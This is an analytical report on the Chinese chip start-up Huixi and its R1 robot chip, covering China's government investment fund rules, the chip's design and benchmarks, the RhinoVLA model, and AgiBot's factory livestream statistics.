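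In June 2026 the office of the State Council, China's central government, issued new rules on private funds that include a crackdown on "debt disguised as equity", according to the rating agency Dagong's *从扩规模到提质量* (2026). In these deals the investor buys shares on paper but is promised a fixed return. A buy-back right that only a missed listing can trigger is less clearly disguised debt, because the investor still shares in the gains and may never use the right.

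### What changed in January 2025

By mid-2024 China had more than 2,000 government investment funds managing about RMB 4.5 trillion, according to *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (杨, 2025). In the same article, He Jie, a member of China's national political advisory body, complained that the funds overlapped heavily and attracted too little outside money. The State Council's guidance of January 2025 was the first national document devoted to these funds.

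It aims to stop cities from using funds to lure companies away from each other. Governments may no longer set up a fund to attract investment, and the State Council encourages them to lower or drop their local-investment ratios. County governments need a higher-level government's approval to start a fund. In principle, one government should not run duplicate funds in the same field, although several funds may support the same project on market terms. The AI and robotics funds could therefore both buy into Huixi without breaking this rule.

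For chip companies, the treatment of losses matters more. A manager who fears blame for one failed investment will avoid risky companies or demand a buy-back. Under the guidance, governments should not judge a fund by the profit or loss of a single project or year, and the State Council encourages them to exempt managers from liability if they did their work properly. Governments may also give venture capital funds longer terms and wait longer before evaluating them. Officials still have to write the local rules that would make the liability exemption dependable.

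In December 2025, several ministries issued 关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法, which requires government investment funds to name their target industries in their founding plans and choose them from those that national policy encourages. The June 2026 rules in principle bar counties from creating new funds and press governments to merge similar or inefficient ones.

New funds still kept appearing. A weekly round-up from June 2026, *一周产业基金｜北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金* (姚, 2026), described two RMB 1 billion funds in Wuhan alone that could buy into a robot-chip company. The city's venture capital group and its partners had launched one for humanoid robots, sensors and chips. The carmaker Dongfeng and two state-owned groups had registered the other, whose investment areas include chips and embodied AI. Beijing added an RMB 22 billion fund managed by Jingguorui. Its founders include nine city-owned companies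 and a district. These funds have different owners, so none of them clearly violates the ban on duplicates, but a start-up could still ask all of them for money.

### Long development and supply security

Investments in chipmakers take a long time to pay back. Huixi started in April 2022, launched the R1 in October 2024 and began volume deliveries of its robot platform in October 2025, three and a half years after it was founded. A fund with five years to invest and three to sell could not back such a company at its founding if the fund was already in its fifth year, because it would have to sell before volume deliveries began. A 15-year fund could make that investment and also pay for a second chip.

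The security argument for public support is that private funds will tend to invest less in domestic robot chips than the country as a whole would want. If foreign suppliers stop selling to China, every Chinese robot maker benefits from having a domestic chip to switch to, including those that had never bought one, but Huixi's investors earn nothing from this until somebody places an order. The State Council asks venture capital funds to help solve "chokepoint" problems, and US export rules give it a reason to. The argument justifies some public support for domestic robot chips, but it doesn't show that Huixi is the right company to receive it, or that buying shares is better than giving grants or guaranteeing orders.

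There is also some evidence that state funds find companies that grow. Beraja and colleagues traced the investments of 1,863 government venture capital funds between 2000 and 2023. Because 82% of the transactions went through other funds, they followed ownership records through up to four layers to reach an operating company. They found 9,623 AI companies that had received government venture capital, and measured each company's output by the number of software products it had made.

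At the time of investment, companies with private backing had made about three times as much software as those with government backing. The government-backed companies then increased their software output faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023, but still made less in total. Their fast growth counts against the view that officials simply waste the money, though some of it may just reflect the low starting point.

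Of the companies with both government and private backing, about 71% received government money first. Direct government investments led to more private investment afterwards than money that came through other funds, especially when a company had little software to show. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors learn something from the government's choice. Investors may also be learning which companies officials will favour later, which is useful whether or not the technology is good.

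Applying this to Huixi takes some care. The researchers identified AI companies by searching business registrations for words such as "big data" and "automation", and found 1.4 million. zhangxinyue reports that Beijing had around 2,400 AI-related companies in March 2025, about 40% of the national total, which implies only about 6,000 nationwide. The researchers' sample evidently includes many businesses that have little in common with a chip designer. Software is also a poor measure of a chip company's output. And Huixi's funding came in the opposite order, since the venture firms Genesis Capital and NIO Capital led its first round, and Shunwei and Xiaomi led the next, about two years before Yizhuang's arm led one.

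Beraja and colleagues warn about corruption and political capture, and say more evidence is needed on whether the funds' contribution to innovation justifies their cost.

### Duplication, politics and the rush to list

Duplication is the best documented objection, since the State Council treats it as a problem. When a dozen cities each want a robot-chip company, they can sustain a dozen designs for the same small market. Each company pays separately for chip design and software, and none may sell enough to recover the cost. Competition also has benefits, because nobody knew in 2022 which design would suit robots, and a government that backed only one could easily have picked badly. But this argument for backing several designs is stronger for early research than for large Series B rounds.

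The best evidence on political selection comes from a field experiment in *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023). The researchers worked with Zero2IPO, a Chinese company that collects data on venture capital and connects funds with investors. In 2019 they surveyed 688 leading fund managers, who together managed nearly USD 1 trillion, with a response rate of 43%. Each manager rated 20 profiles of hypothetical investors. The researchers built the profiles from parts of real ones and randomly varied the details, including whether the investor had government ties. Managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO had promised to use the ratings to introduce them to real investors.

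On average, the managers disliked investors with government ties and would have given up nearly USD 70 million of potential investment to avoid them, according to a brief from Stanford's SCCEI, *Do China’s Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*. The dislike came entirely from managers not owned by the government, and was strongest among the best performers. Managers specialising in new technology also disliked state money more than managers in state-dominated industries did. In follow-up surveys, managers complained mainly about political interference in investment decisions.

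If start-ups share the fund managers' dislike of state investors, the strongest ones will take private money when they can, and state funds will have to choose from the rest. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. It asked fund managers about their own investors, and start-ups may think differently about a shareholder who can also help with land, permits or customers. The managers also didn't dislike local governments, and if anything slightly favoured them. Yizhuang is clearly local, but the Beijing AI fund is harder to classify because Beijing ranks as a province and the Stanford brief groups provincial investors with central ones. Huixi's founder holds a majority of the votes, which limits interference from either investor.

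State-controlled and partly state-owned institutions supplied more than 80% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity and venture capital funds in the first half of 2024. Even an excellent company will find it difficult to avoid them if it needs hundreds of millions of yuan, so state money is not a sign that private investors turned a company down.

There is less evidence that state funds push companies to list too early, but the credit analyst 周 (2025), in *加速政府投资基金的规范化及市场化运营*, points to a conflict in their incentives between preserving state assets and investing patiently. A fund near the end of an eight-year life needs buyers for the shares it holds, and a buy-back deadline can push a company to list before its product is ready. The 2023 robotics policy also promised to help innovative companies list quickly on the Beijing Stock Exchange, and officials could count a listing as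 a success whatever happened to the shares afterwards.

Huixi filed to list soon after the state-led round, but the timing doesn't show that the new funds were in a hurry to sell. The company's first private investors had held their shares for more than three years and have at least as much reason to want a sale. If the AI fund has until 2039, it can wait longer than any of them.

### What the fund's choice says about Huixi

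Before agreeing to a price for the shares, the lead investor will have seen information that outsiders can't, such as orders, chip prices, customer complaints and the schedule for the next chip. A company with no working product or no real customers would probably not have passed that review, particularly since private firms also invested in the round.

The fund's 16 investments in a city with about 2,400 AI companies also make it look more selective than it was in choosing Huixi. Most of those companies don't make chips, and very few can have a robot processor in volume delivery. If the city fund, whose mandate includes AI chips, wanted a robot-chip company, it had to choose from those few. Being the best candidate in Beijing is much easier than being better than Nvidia or a rival in Shanghai or Shenzhen.

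The fund can also sensibly invest in a company that will probably fail. If the city values a domestic supply of robot chips, a one-in-three chance of getting one may be worth the money, while a private investor at the same price would want better odds or a bigger payoff. The rules on tolerating losses allow the fund to take such risks. Its decision to invest is therefore good evidence that Huixi suits Beijing's industrial plans and has passed a serious examination, but only weak evidence that its chips will win customers.

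The terms would better indicate how confident an investor is in Huixi. Investing RMB 500 million with no right to sell the shares back would show far more confidence than investing RMB 50 million with a guaranteed buy-back.

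## From car chip to robot chip: Huixi's R1

### Three founders from Tsinghua

Huixi began as a car-chip company. Xu Ningyi founded it in April 2022 with two other graduates of Beijing's Tsinghua University, Zhang Jianyong and He Guanghui.

Xu had already taken AI chips from design into large-scale use. He ran the hardware computing group at Microsoft Research Asia, where he led work on a custom accelerator for Microsoft's very large data centres. He then became principal architect of Baidu's chip department and led the design of Kunlun, which 杨 calls the first Chinese cloud chip that could both train and run AI models. Later he advised SenseTime on custom computing and was a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. 芯东西 reports that he was also chief executive of another chip company, 阵量智能.

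Zhang had worked for a chip customer, the carmaker NIO, where he was assistant vice president for autonomous driving and developed the company's first driver-assistance functions. He also led the work that put two foreign chips, Mobileye's EyeQ4 and Nvidia's Orin, into production cars. He Guanghui is a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who studies energy-efficient chips and the connections between high-performance chips. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* lists all three founders among its 14 authors.

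Their first investors came from the same circles. NIO Capital co-led the angel round, and Xiaomi co-led the angel-plus round, which SenseTime's Guoxiang fund joined. In July 2023 Jingwei Hirain, a car electronics supplier, led a "strategic" round of several hundred million yuan. Several of these backers were potential customers or had close ties to one.

The sources disagree on some dates and lead investors, probably because months often pass between signing and announcement. 杨 describes an angel round in December 2022, led by Xiaomi, that raised more than USD 50 million. This is probably the angel-plus round, for which 王 gives a similar size and which 芯东西 reports Huixi announced in February 2023. 杨's Series A of September 2024 could easily be the A1 round that 王 dates to January 2025, since Yizhuang took part in both.

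### A car chip without a car

Huixi launched the R1 on 17 October 2024 at a conference on connected vehicles in Beijing. According to *Huixi Technology launches Guangzhi R1 high-performance smart driving chip* (Gabriella, 2024), the company presented the R1 as a complete package for carmakers. The package included the chip, a plug-in card, a reference design for a domain controller, and RINA, a system for driving in cities without high-definition maps. Huixi said RINA would cut system costs by 40% and help a carmaker reach mass production within 12 months.

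Twelve months later, the R1 was still not in a mass-produced car. 王 reports that Xiaomi and NIO, the investors Huixi had been counting on, either designed their own driving chips or used Nvidia's. 王 is the only source for this account, but it fits Huixi's decision to reposition itself in 2025, and no coverage of the financing names a car model that uses the chip.

Huixi gives a rosier account in its exhibitor entry for the August 2026 World Robot Conference, which lists driver assistance for passenger cars as one of three markets for its "mass-produced solutions", alongside robots and driverless delivery vehicles. Huixi may have had small car orders in 2026, or the phrase may cover products that are ready for mass production but have no buyer, which the Chinese term *liangchan* can also mean. The claim about delivery vehicles also looks overstated, because 王 describes Huixi's work with the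 vehicle maker 九识智能 as integration testing.

The carmakers' choice is weak evidence of the R1's quality. NIO already had driving software on Orin, partly thanks to Zhang's own work there. To switch to the R1, it would have had to rewrite that software and repeat the safety tests, and Huixi had no record in cars. A large carmaker can also develop its own chip, spread the cost over hundreds of thousands of vehicles, and avoid depending on a supplier.

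Xiaomi held shares in Huixi but still took its business elsewhere. This is another reason not to treat the February 2026 investments by AgiBot and Galbot as a promise of orders.

Huixi then looked for another use for its chip. Volume deliveries of its robot platform began in October 2025, a year after the launch, so the company roughly met its 12-month target, but with a different kind of customer. Since then, AgiBot's Genie G2 and other robots that use the R1 have given it a market. Huixi has no publicly known financing round between January 2025 and February 2026, so it probably paid for the whole change of direction with money it had raised to enter the car industry.

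### What is on the chip

The robot chip appears to be the same silicon as the car chip. At the 2024 launch, Huixi said the R1 had a 7-nanometre process, an eight-core accelerator and about 500 TOPS. *RhinoVLA Technical Report*, from June 2026, lists the same three figures but describes the R1 as a chip "designed for embodied intelligence". A redesign would normally have changed at least one of them, so any optimisation for robots is probably in the software and the circuit boards.

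The accelerator's cores use SIMT ("single instruction, multiple threads"), in which each core applies one instruction to many numbers at once, much as a graphics processor does. Huixi designed the instruction set itself and describes it as Turing-complete, which means that programmers can in principle express any computation in it. Some AI accelerators instead have fixed circuits for common operations, so any other operations that new kinds of network require have to run on the slower general processor cores.

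This flexibility helped Huixi survive the move from cars to robots. π0, a forerunner of the VLA whose two-part layout Huixi later copied, came out in October 2024, the same month the R1 launched. Huixi's designers must have settled the circuits well before then, but the chip could still run the new type of model. Programmability usually requires extra circuitry and more energy for each operation, but Huixi hasn't published the figures that would show how much.

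The general processor cores are 24 Arm Cortex-A78AEs, which run the operating system, the motion control and everything else outside the neural networks. Gabriella gives their combined speed as more than 420,000 DMIPS, or about 17,500 per core. DMIPS is a score from an old benchmark of simple instructions. "AE" marks the car version of the core. Two of these cores can run the same program in lockstep while a circuit compares the results to catch hardware faults immediately. A pair in lockstep does the work of one core, so a robot maker who ran every core this way would have the equivalent of 12 cores.

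Huixi also says the chip meets ASIL-D, the strictest of the four grades in the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, and EVITA Full, the highest of three classes of hardware protection against hackers in cars.

王 rates the R1's computing power at twice that of Orin-X, the car version of Nvidia's older Orin chip. But the R1's memory bandwidth is in the "200 GB/s class", about the same as the 203 GB/s that Huixi's engineers list for Orin. The R1 therefore has no advantage over Orin in any part of a model where speed is limited mainly by how fast weights load from memory.

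With up to 45 billion transistors, the R1 must be large. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from the same 7-nanometre generation, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At that density, the R1 would cover about 690 square millimetres, and a standard wafer would hold about 80 of them. These are rough estimates, since Huixi may have packed the transistors more tightly or split them between several dies. A chip of this size is expensive to make, but who manufactures it matters even more than the cost because of US export rules.

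### The MAX, the PRO and the modules

In August 2026 Huixi began selling the R1 in two versions. The R1 MAX matches the original chip, so it is probably the same chip renamed.

| | R1 MAX | R1 PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Peak computing power, INT8 | 500 TOPS | 375 TOPS |
| Processor cores | 24 Cortex-A78AE | 16 Cortex-A78AE |
| Accelerator cores | 8 | Unpublished (6 would fit) |
| Memory bandwidth | About 200 GB/s | Unpublished |
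| Maximum memory | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Peak at 16 bits | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Power draw | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Price | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The PRO is very likely the same die with some parts switched off. The two versions share an architecture and a package design, according to 芯东西, and 375 is exactly six-eighths of 500. Chipmakers often do this with large dies so that when a manufacturing defect spoils one core, they can disable it and sell the chip as a cheaper model. The shared package may also let a robot maker design one circuit board for both versions.

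Huixi intends the PRO for large deployments in fixed settings, according to Gasgoo's *Huixi Intelligent, XBOT Partner on Restaurant Robot Deployment* (2026). It is unclear whether the PRO can run Huixi's own VLA fast enough. If every stage slowed down in proportion to the lost computing power, one pass would take 114 ms instead of 85.54 ms. That is 8.8 passes a second, below Huixi's target of 10. Stages limited by memory bandwidth would slow down less if the PRO has the full bandwidth, so the real rate is probably between 8.8 and 11.7 passes a second.

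A robot maker who doesn't want to design a board around the bare chip can buy one of two modules, the RCM500 or the RCM400. The name comes from the RCM plug-in card that Huixi offered carmakers in 2024. Judging by the numbers, the RCM500 appears to carry a MAX and the RCM400 a PRO, with 375 rounded up to 400. Huixi has published only the names, and an engineer choosing a module would also need at least its memory capacity, size, connectors and cooling requirements. RoboR is a more complete product, a finished domain controller for robots.

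The most serious gap is the missing power figure. Huixi describes its accelerator as energy-efficient but gives no number for any workload. A car with a 75 kWh battery could run a 100-watt computer for 750 hours, but a robot with a 1 kWh battery could run it for only ten, even if its motors used no power.

Price and power use could well be the R1's best selling points. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) ranked accelerators for robots by cost, energy and time. It found that a modest chip of the right size can beat a flagship graphics processor on cost and energy while still meeting the time limit. The R1 might do well in such a ranking, but the public figures allow a comparison only on time.

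### RPU, RISE and the software

Huixi has three brand names for the layers of its technology, and it uses them rather loosely. RPU is the computing core, the part of the R1 that does the AI arithmetic. RISE is the platform around the chip. According to Gasgoo, it includes modules, domain controllers, software tools and model deployment. Huixi also credits RISE with "500 TOPS", but that is the chip's own figure, so the platform doesn't add computing power. RhinoVLA is the model.

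The software sits between the chip and the model. 王 lists its parts as a model framework, compiler, operator library, runtime, middleware, operating system, simulation and real-time control. The compiler translates a neural network into instructions for the R1. The operator library holds hand-tuned programs for common steps, such as multiplying two matrices. The runtime assigns and schedules each core's work while the robot is working. Middleware passes data between programs, for example from a camera driver to the VLA.

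A chip start-up needs all of this because customers compare whole systems. Nvidia has spent almost twenty years on its equivalent, CUDA, and a robot maker who picks an Nvidia module gets software that thousands of developers have already debugged. Huixi has to offer something close to that for far fewer users.

Huixi needs RhinoVLA for much the same reason. Customers can start from a model that already runs well on the R1 instead of one written for Nvidia. Huixi Intelligence's *RhinoVLA 预训练权重* publishes the pretrained weights as a single checkpoint file, so outsiders can use their own hardware to test how well the model controls a robot. To check its speed on the R1, they would also need the chip and Huixi's compiler.

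### How well RhinoVLA works

Huixi's engineers built RhinoVLA to reduce the chip's workload. They first timed π0.5, a well-known VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, on a Jetson AGX Orin. One pass took 858 ms, including 528 ms in the vision-language backbone. Three large matrix multiplications, repeated in every layer, took about three-quarters of the backbone's time.

The arithmetic in such a multiplication is

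operations = 2 × tokens × inputs × outputs,

so with a fixed layer size it grows in proportion to the number of tokens. π0.5 turns each picture into 256 tokens. The engineers chose Alibaba's Qwen3-VL as their backbone because it needs only 64. With three cameras, that is 192 picture tokens instead of 768.

Their second problem was that robots have different bodies. One has two arms with grippers and another has one arm and a five-fingered hand, so the tenth number in a command list can control an elbow on one and a wheel on the other. RhinoVLA gives every robot the same list of 72 slots with fixed meanings. The first seven are always the joints of the first arm and the next seven those of the second, followed by two grippers, 16 slots for each hand, and the head, torso and wheels. A mask switches off the slots for parts a particular robot lacks. Labels such as "head" or "left wrist" identify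 the cameras in the same way.

Each robot also gets a small adapter, a set of extra weights that corrects for its mechanics. A new model of robot then needs only an adapter and some statistics about its movements. The rest of the network and the compiled program for the R1 stay the same, which is convenient for a chip supplier with many small customers. In Huixi's test, however, the adapters reduced the average error in predicted arm movements by only just over 1%, from 0.0446 to 0.0440.

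The abstract of the technical report describes RhinoVLA's performance as comparable to π0.5's. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, RhinoVLA succeeded 90.0% of the time and π0.5 96.9%, so RhinoVLA failed about three times as often. It beat π0 (86.0%) and OpenVLA (76.5%). On the long tasks, its success rate was 82.4%, ten points below π0.5's.

Another problem with the simulation result is that it doesn't test the pretrained model that customers can download. For LIBERO, the engineers started from the general-purpose Qwen model and trained a new action expert on the benchmark's own demonstrations, without using the weights they had pretrained on robot data. The 90.0% is therefore evidence only for the design of the network.

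The real-robot tests did use the pretrained model, after some further training on each task. "Familiar" below means the same robot and workspace as in that training, and "new" means a different robot, workspace or arrangement of objects.

| Robot and task | RhinoVLA, familiar | RhinoVLA, new | π0.5, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot G2: sort three objects into their bins | 58% | 24% | 18% |
| AgiBot G1: fold a towel with both arms | 67% | 43% | Not tested |
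| Galbot G1: red bag to the far bin | Not tested | 100% | 100% |
| Galbot G1: black fan to the middle bin | Not tested | 40% | Not tested |
| Galbot G1: white foam to the near bin | Not tested | 20% | Not tested |

Huixi doesn't give the number of trials. If each model had 50, 24% against 18% would be 12 successes against 9, a difference that could easily be chance. So the result is weak evidence that RhinoVLA generalises better than π0.5.

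The sorting task is hard because the robot has to place three objects correctly in a row. If each placement has an equal and independent chance of success, a 24% overall success rate means about 62% per object, and 58% means about 83%. Those rates are respectable for a research model but far too low for a factory.

AgiBot's public datasets supplied the robot data for the training run, including nearly 3,000 hours from its G1. The Galbot robot was new to the model, so it is encouraging that the model scored 100% on one Galbot task and unsurprising that it scored 20% on another.

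### How much of the speed comes from the chip

RhinoVLA ran at 11.69 passes a second on the R1, more than ten times the speed of π0.5 in the Orin test. But the tests used different models, and the engineers had tuned only one model for its chip. They published no results for RhinoVLA on Orin.

The published layer sizes allow a rough estimate of how hard the R1 works. Each weight needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The vision encoder's layers have about 0.30 billion weights and process 256 patches from each of three pictures. The language model's layers have about 1.41 billion and process at least 192 tokens. Together that is

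2 × 0.30 billion × 768 + 2 × 1.41 billion × 192 = about 1.0 trillion operations.

The R1 takes 45 ms for these two stages, so it performs about 22 trillion operations a second. This is less than 5% of the advertised 500 TOPS. Even if the chip's 16-bit peak is half its 8-bit peak, as on many chips, the share is only about 9%.

For Orin, Huixi's engineers assumed a sustained rate of 17.2 trillion operations per second, 40% of its 16-bit peak. At that rate, Orin would finish the same two stages in about 58 ms. Actual software may not reach 40%, and π0.5 with standard PyTorch fell far short of that. Still, the estimate suggests that a well-tuned Orin might run RhinoVLA not much slower than the R1 does, and that much of the gain comes from tuning and from using fewer tokens.

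Memory bandwidth alone doesn't explain the low rate. At 200 GB/s, the R1 can read the language model's 1.41 GB of 8-bit weights in 7 ms, but the stage takes 20.78 ms. The remaining time is probably spent on small operations, moving intermediate results and waiting between steps, all of which better software can reduce.

One of Huixi's measurements is hard to reconcile with the chip's stated bandwidth of 200 GB/s. The engineers timed a single large matrix multiplication from π0.5 at 191 microseconds with 16-bit weights and 113 with 8-bit weights, 1.69 times as fast. But the matrix has 2,048 × 16,384 weights, or 33.6 MB at 8 bits, and just reading it at 200 GB/s would take 168 microseconds. Perhaps they repeated the test with the weights already on the chip, or timed only part of the multiplication. In a complete run, each layer has to fetch its own weights, so the gain could be larger or smaller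 than 1.69.

### Moving a model from Nvidia's software to the R1

A robot maker running a VLA on a Jetson Orin can move some of its software to the R1 easily. Both chips have Cortex-A78AE cores, so programs that plan paths or control joints may need little more than recompiling, provided they don't call Nvidia's libraries. Camera drivers are harder to move because they depend on the circuits of the particular board.

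The neural network is the difficult part. Developers usually write it in PyTorch, and Nvidia's software turns each step into a kernel, a small program for the graphics processor. Those kernels don't run on the R1, so the robot maker has to export the network as a list of operations and pass it through Huixi's compiler. If the operator library lacks one of the operations, somebody has to write it, which is at least possible because the instruction set is Turing-complete.

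RhinoVLA combines 8-bit weights with 16-bit intermediate results, so the weights have to be converted back to 16 bits for multiplication. The engineers wrote a program that overlaps loading, converting and multiplying, because converting all the weights first and writing out the copies can take as much time as the smaller weights save. They also spread the stored weights evenly over the memory channels so that the eight cores don't wait for the same one.

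Nvidia's processors divide much of their internal memory among the individual computing units, while the R1 has one larger pool, called a scratchpad, and software controls what goes into it. For the attention step, in which the network compares every token with the others, the engineers cut the data into blocks that fit the scratchpad and kept the intermediate results there. They report that this step runs at more than 80% of the chip's peak rate. They also merged neighbouring operations so that results don't have to go to main memory and back.

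Finally, they processed the three camera images in one batch, since a single image doesn't give the cores enough work. This cut the vision stage from 34.52 to 24.31 ms.

Altogether the tuning doubled the speed from 5.84 to 11.69 passes a second. It cut the time per pass by about 86 ms, of which batching accounts for only 10 ms. Nearly all the rest came from the compiler work and the change of precision, the two jobs that need the most knowledge of the chip. A customer who got the model running but didn't tune it might get only half the speed.

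The robot maker must retest the robot after each of these steps. A change in rounding shifts every predicted movement slightly, and a drop in the success rate may appear only after hundreds of attempts. The robot maker must then decide whether to maintain two versions of its software or give up the option of returning to Nvidia.

Gasgoo reports that Wall-OSS-0.5, a model from the robot company X Square Robot, now runs on the R1 by itself, but does not give its speed. The restaurant-robot brand XBOT has agreed to set up a joint technical team with Huixi to adapt its operating system to the platform. Arrangements like this make the chip easier for customers to adopt, but they take up Huixi's engineers, and the company can't do the same for every small robot maker in China.

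### What a robot gains from a car chip

A car-grade chip suits robots because both cars and robots have to combine data from several cameras and other sensors, react within a fraction of a second, and keep working through vibration and temperature changes. The 24 processor cores are also useful for a robot's conventional control programs. Huixi markets the R1 MAX as a single computer for both a robot's "brain" (the large model) and its "cerebellum" (motion control).

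The chip's safety features carry over to robots only in part. Lockstep cores would be valuable in a robot that works next to people, since an undetected fault could swing an arm into someone. But ASIL-D belongs to a standard for road vehicles, and inspectors assess factory robots under other rules, such as ISO 10218. A robot maker can reuse some of the chip's safety evidence but still has to prove that the whole machine is safe. A small vacuuming or restaurant robot may not need this level of protection, in which case its maker would pay for circuits the robot never uses. It may not need the highest class of protection against hackers either, though any robot connected to the internet needs some.

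RINA, the city-driving system, is of no use to a robot arm. Part of the chip's image-processing capacity may also go unused. Cars often carry several 8-megapixel cameras, while RhinoVLA shrinks its three pictures to 256 × 256 pixels each. Together they have about 0.2 million pixels, a fortieth of a single picture from one of those car cameras.

Some engineers would rather design a new chip than adapt an existing one. Xu Feixiang, who left Nvidia to found the chip start-up 聿核科技, told 创业邦 in October 2026 that robots respond slowly partly because of basic weaknesses in existing chip architectures. Xu is selling an alternative, so this is not a neutral opinion, but the R1's 22 trillion operations a second, out of an advertised 500 trillion, give it some support.

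Reusing a car chip in robots makes economic sense, at least for now. A large 7-nanometre chip is expensive to design, and in 2022 there was no robot market that could have covered the cost. Nvidia also sold its Orin chip to both carmakers and robot makers. By reusing the R1, Huixi could deliver to robot companies in 2025, whereas a new design started that year would not have been ready until about 2027 or 2028.

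Huixi's further plans for the R1 include training on the robot itself, so the robot could learn from its own attempts without sending the data elsewhere. Training needs more memory than running a finished model, because the computer must store intermediate results and calculate a correction for each weight it changes. Huixi could limit the extra memory needed by training only the small adapters.

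Huixi has published no specifications for the new generation of chips that the October money is meant to fund. More memory bandwidth would help a VLA like RhinoVLA most. If the action expert makes ten passes over its weights, as is usual for this type of model, the R1 takes about 20 of that stage's 36.71 ms to read them. Doubling the bandwidth would then save about 10 ms.

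## AgiBot's Genie G2 and other robots that use the R1

Huixi's most prominent evidence that the R1 works outside a laboratory comes from a tablet factory in Nanchang owned by Longcheer, which designs and builds devices for other brands. From 23 to 28 June 2026, AgiBot showed eight Genie G2 robots working there in a live broadcast. Huixi says robots with the R1 did this work.

### Six days in Nanchang

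G2s had been at the factory for six months by then. They started on a secondary line in December 2025 and joined the main line in mid-March, according to 上观新闻's *打破两个全球纪录，智元第1.5万台机器人下线，6天直播成功率99.99%* (2026). In April, two of them completed over 2,000 tasks without an error in eight hours, while more than 200,000 people watched online. AgiBot (2026) called the project the first large deployment of embodied AI in core consumer electronics production.

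The June broadcast covered the last full inspection before the tablets leave the factory. The robots stood in a row along a conveyor. Each took a tablet from the belt, turned, slid it into a test machine, and after the test sorted it as good or defective. The four tests checked the multimedia interface, the sound, stray radio emissions, and "coupling", which in this industry usually means a check of the antennas.

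The robots worked the factory's hours, 8 am to 7 pm, as 高 (2026) reported in *智元精灵G2开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖真实作业直播*. 何 (2026), in *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！*, gives totals of more than 64 hours of work and 17,625 items, with a success rate of 99.99%. Six 11-hour shifts make 66 hours, so the 64 hours must be clock time, not a sum over the eight robots.

The broadcast was also a publicity event. AgiBot's 15,000th robot came off the production line on the broadcast's last day, a coincidence that Zhang (2026) put in the headline *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*.

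Early in the broadcast, communication between a robot and a test machine failed, and the machine didn't close its door in time. The test cycle stopped, the next tablet arrived, and a person had to separate two tablets that ended up on top of each other. The robot reported the fault, worked at other stations and came back when the machine was running again. The interruption lasted about two minutes.

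Longcheer's staff had dealt with much worse faults. Li Long, who runs the company's robot business, told 上观新闻 that they had found and fixed about 60 problems in the roughly 100 days since the robots joined the line. Robots had misread their sensors and bumped into each other. Changes in the surroundings had thrown off their positioning, and commands had been lost because two machines used different communication protocols. The June fault was at least related to the lost commands, so either the repair was incomplete or commands could be lost in more than one way.

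### One failure or two

AgiBot published a percentage but not the number of failures. With 17,625 items, one failure gives a success rate of 99.994% and two give 99.989%, which both round to 99.99%. Three would give 99.98%.

With so few failures, chance could have affected the observed rates considerably, so the table gives exact 95% intervals. If the true failure rate were at the upper end of an interval, a result at least this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. A result at least this bad would be equally rare if the true rate were at the lower end. The last two rows convert the rates using the line's average pace of about 2,940 items a day.

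| | If one item failed | If two items failed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure rate | 0.006% | 0.011% |
| 95% interval | 0.00014% to 0.032% | 0.0014% to 0.041% |
| Best case | One failure in 237 working days | One failure in 25 working days |
| Worst case | About one failure a day | Six failures in five days |

The one clue to the actual number of failures is a report by 上观新闻 that the fault lowered the success rate from 100% to about 99.96%. AgiBot had counted 3,086 items without a failure on the first day, so a single failure after that would have left the cumulative rate at 99.97%. Two failures, one for each stacked tablet, would give 99.96% after about 5,000 items, which the robots probably reached on the second afternoon. But if 99.96% was the rate for the second day alone, one failure fits better.

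Li said he would be very satisfied with 99.9%. The broadcast supports that figure well, because even the worst-case failure rate in the table is less than half the 0.1% he would accept. It doesn't establish 99.99%, which would have required the robots to handle about 30,000 items in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence. That is ten days' work at the same pace.

The intervals also assume failures are independent and the rate stays constant. Neither is quite true on a factory line, where one fault can spoil several tablets and a change of lighting can affect every robot at once. The robots had also had 100 days of fixes on this particular line. Li says each new job needs its own training with the algorithm team, so robots in a second factory would probably start with a much higher failure rate.

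AgiBot hasn't explained what it counts as a failure. A robot that sets a tablet down badly, lifts it and tries again, as 朱 described, presumably counts as a success. 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026) says the work needed no "continuous" human intervention, so people may have helped occasionally. The broadcast drew 20.45 million views, so AgiBot would have found it hard to hide a robot that kept dropping tablets. But the totals are AgiBot's own, and no outside body seems to have checked them.

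### Tablets or operations

The output per robot is

17,625 ÷ (8 robots × 64 hours) = 34 an hour, or one every 105 seconds.

Throughput was higher on the first day. 高 gives AgiBot's figure of 3,086 items in 10 hours, 12 minutes and 47 seconds, or 38 per robot per hour. The average over the other five days was just under 34. The robots may have slowed down, or the line may have sent them fewer tablets.

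It isn't clear what the 17,625 refers to. 何 reports it as output, while 紫牛新闻 reports it as operations. The confusion may come from AgiBot, whose first-day figure, as 高 reports it, is a "number of operations" followed by the Chinese counting word for items.

If every tablet goes through all four tests, the number of loadings is four times the number of tablets. If 17,625 is the number of tablets, the robots loaded test machines about 70,500 times, and each robot did so every 26 seconds. If 17,625 is the number of loadings, only about 4,400 tablets passed through, or 69 an hour for the whole row of robots.

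The April broadcast supports the higher count. Two robots completed just over 2,000 tasks in eight hours, so each averaged one every 29 seconds, which is much closer to 26 seconds than to 105. This isn't conclusive, because the April robots worked at a single station and may have spent less time waiting for the test machines.

If AgiBot calculated its 99.99% success rate over 70,500 loadings, there were between four and ten failures instead of one or two.

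### What the broadcast can show about a chip

The figures, whatever their exact values, are for a whole robot on a prepared line, and the computer is only one part of that. None of the problems Li described obviously came from a lack of computing power. A faster chip would not have closed the test machine's door, for example.

The job is also not very demanding for an AI chip, because the robots relied partly on printed QR codes and a force sensor. The broadcast is therefore poor evidence that the robots' computer can run a large VLA quickly. Huixi's own timings of RhinoVLA are better evidence.

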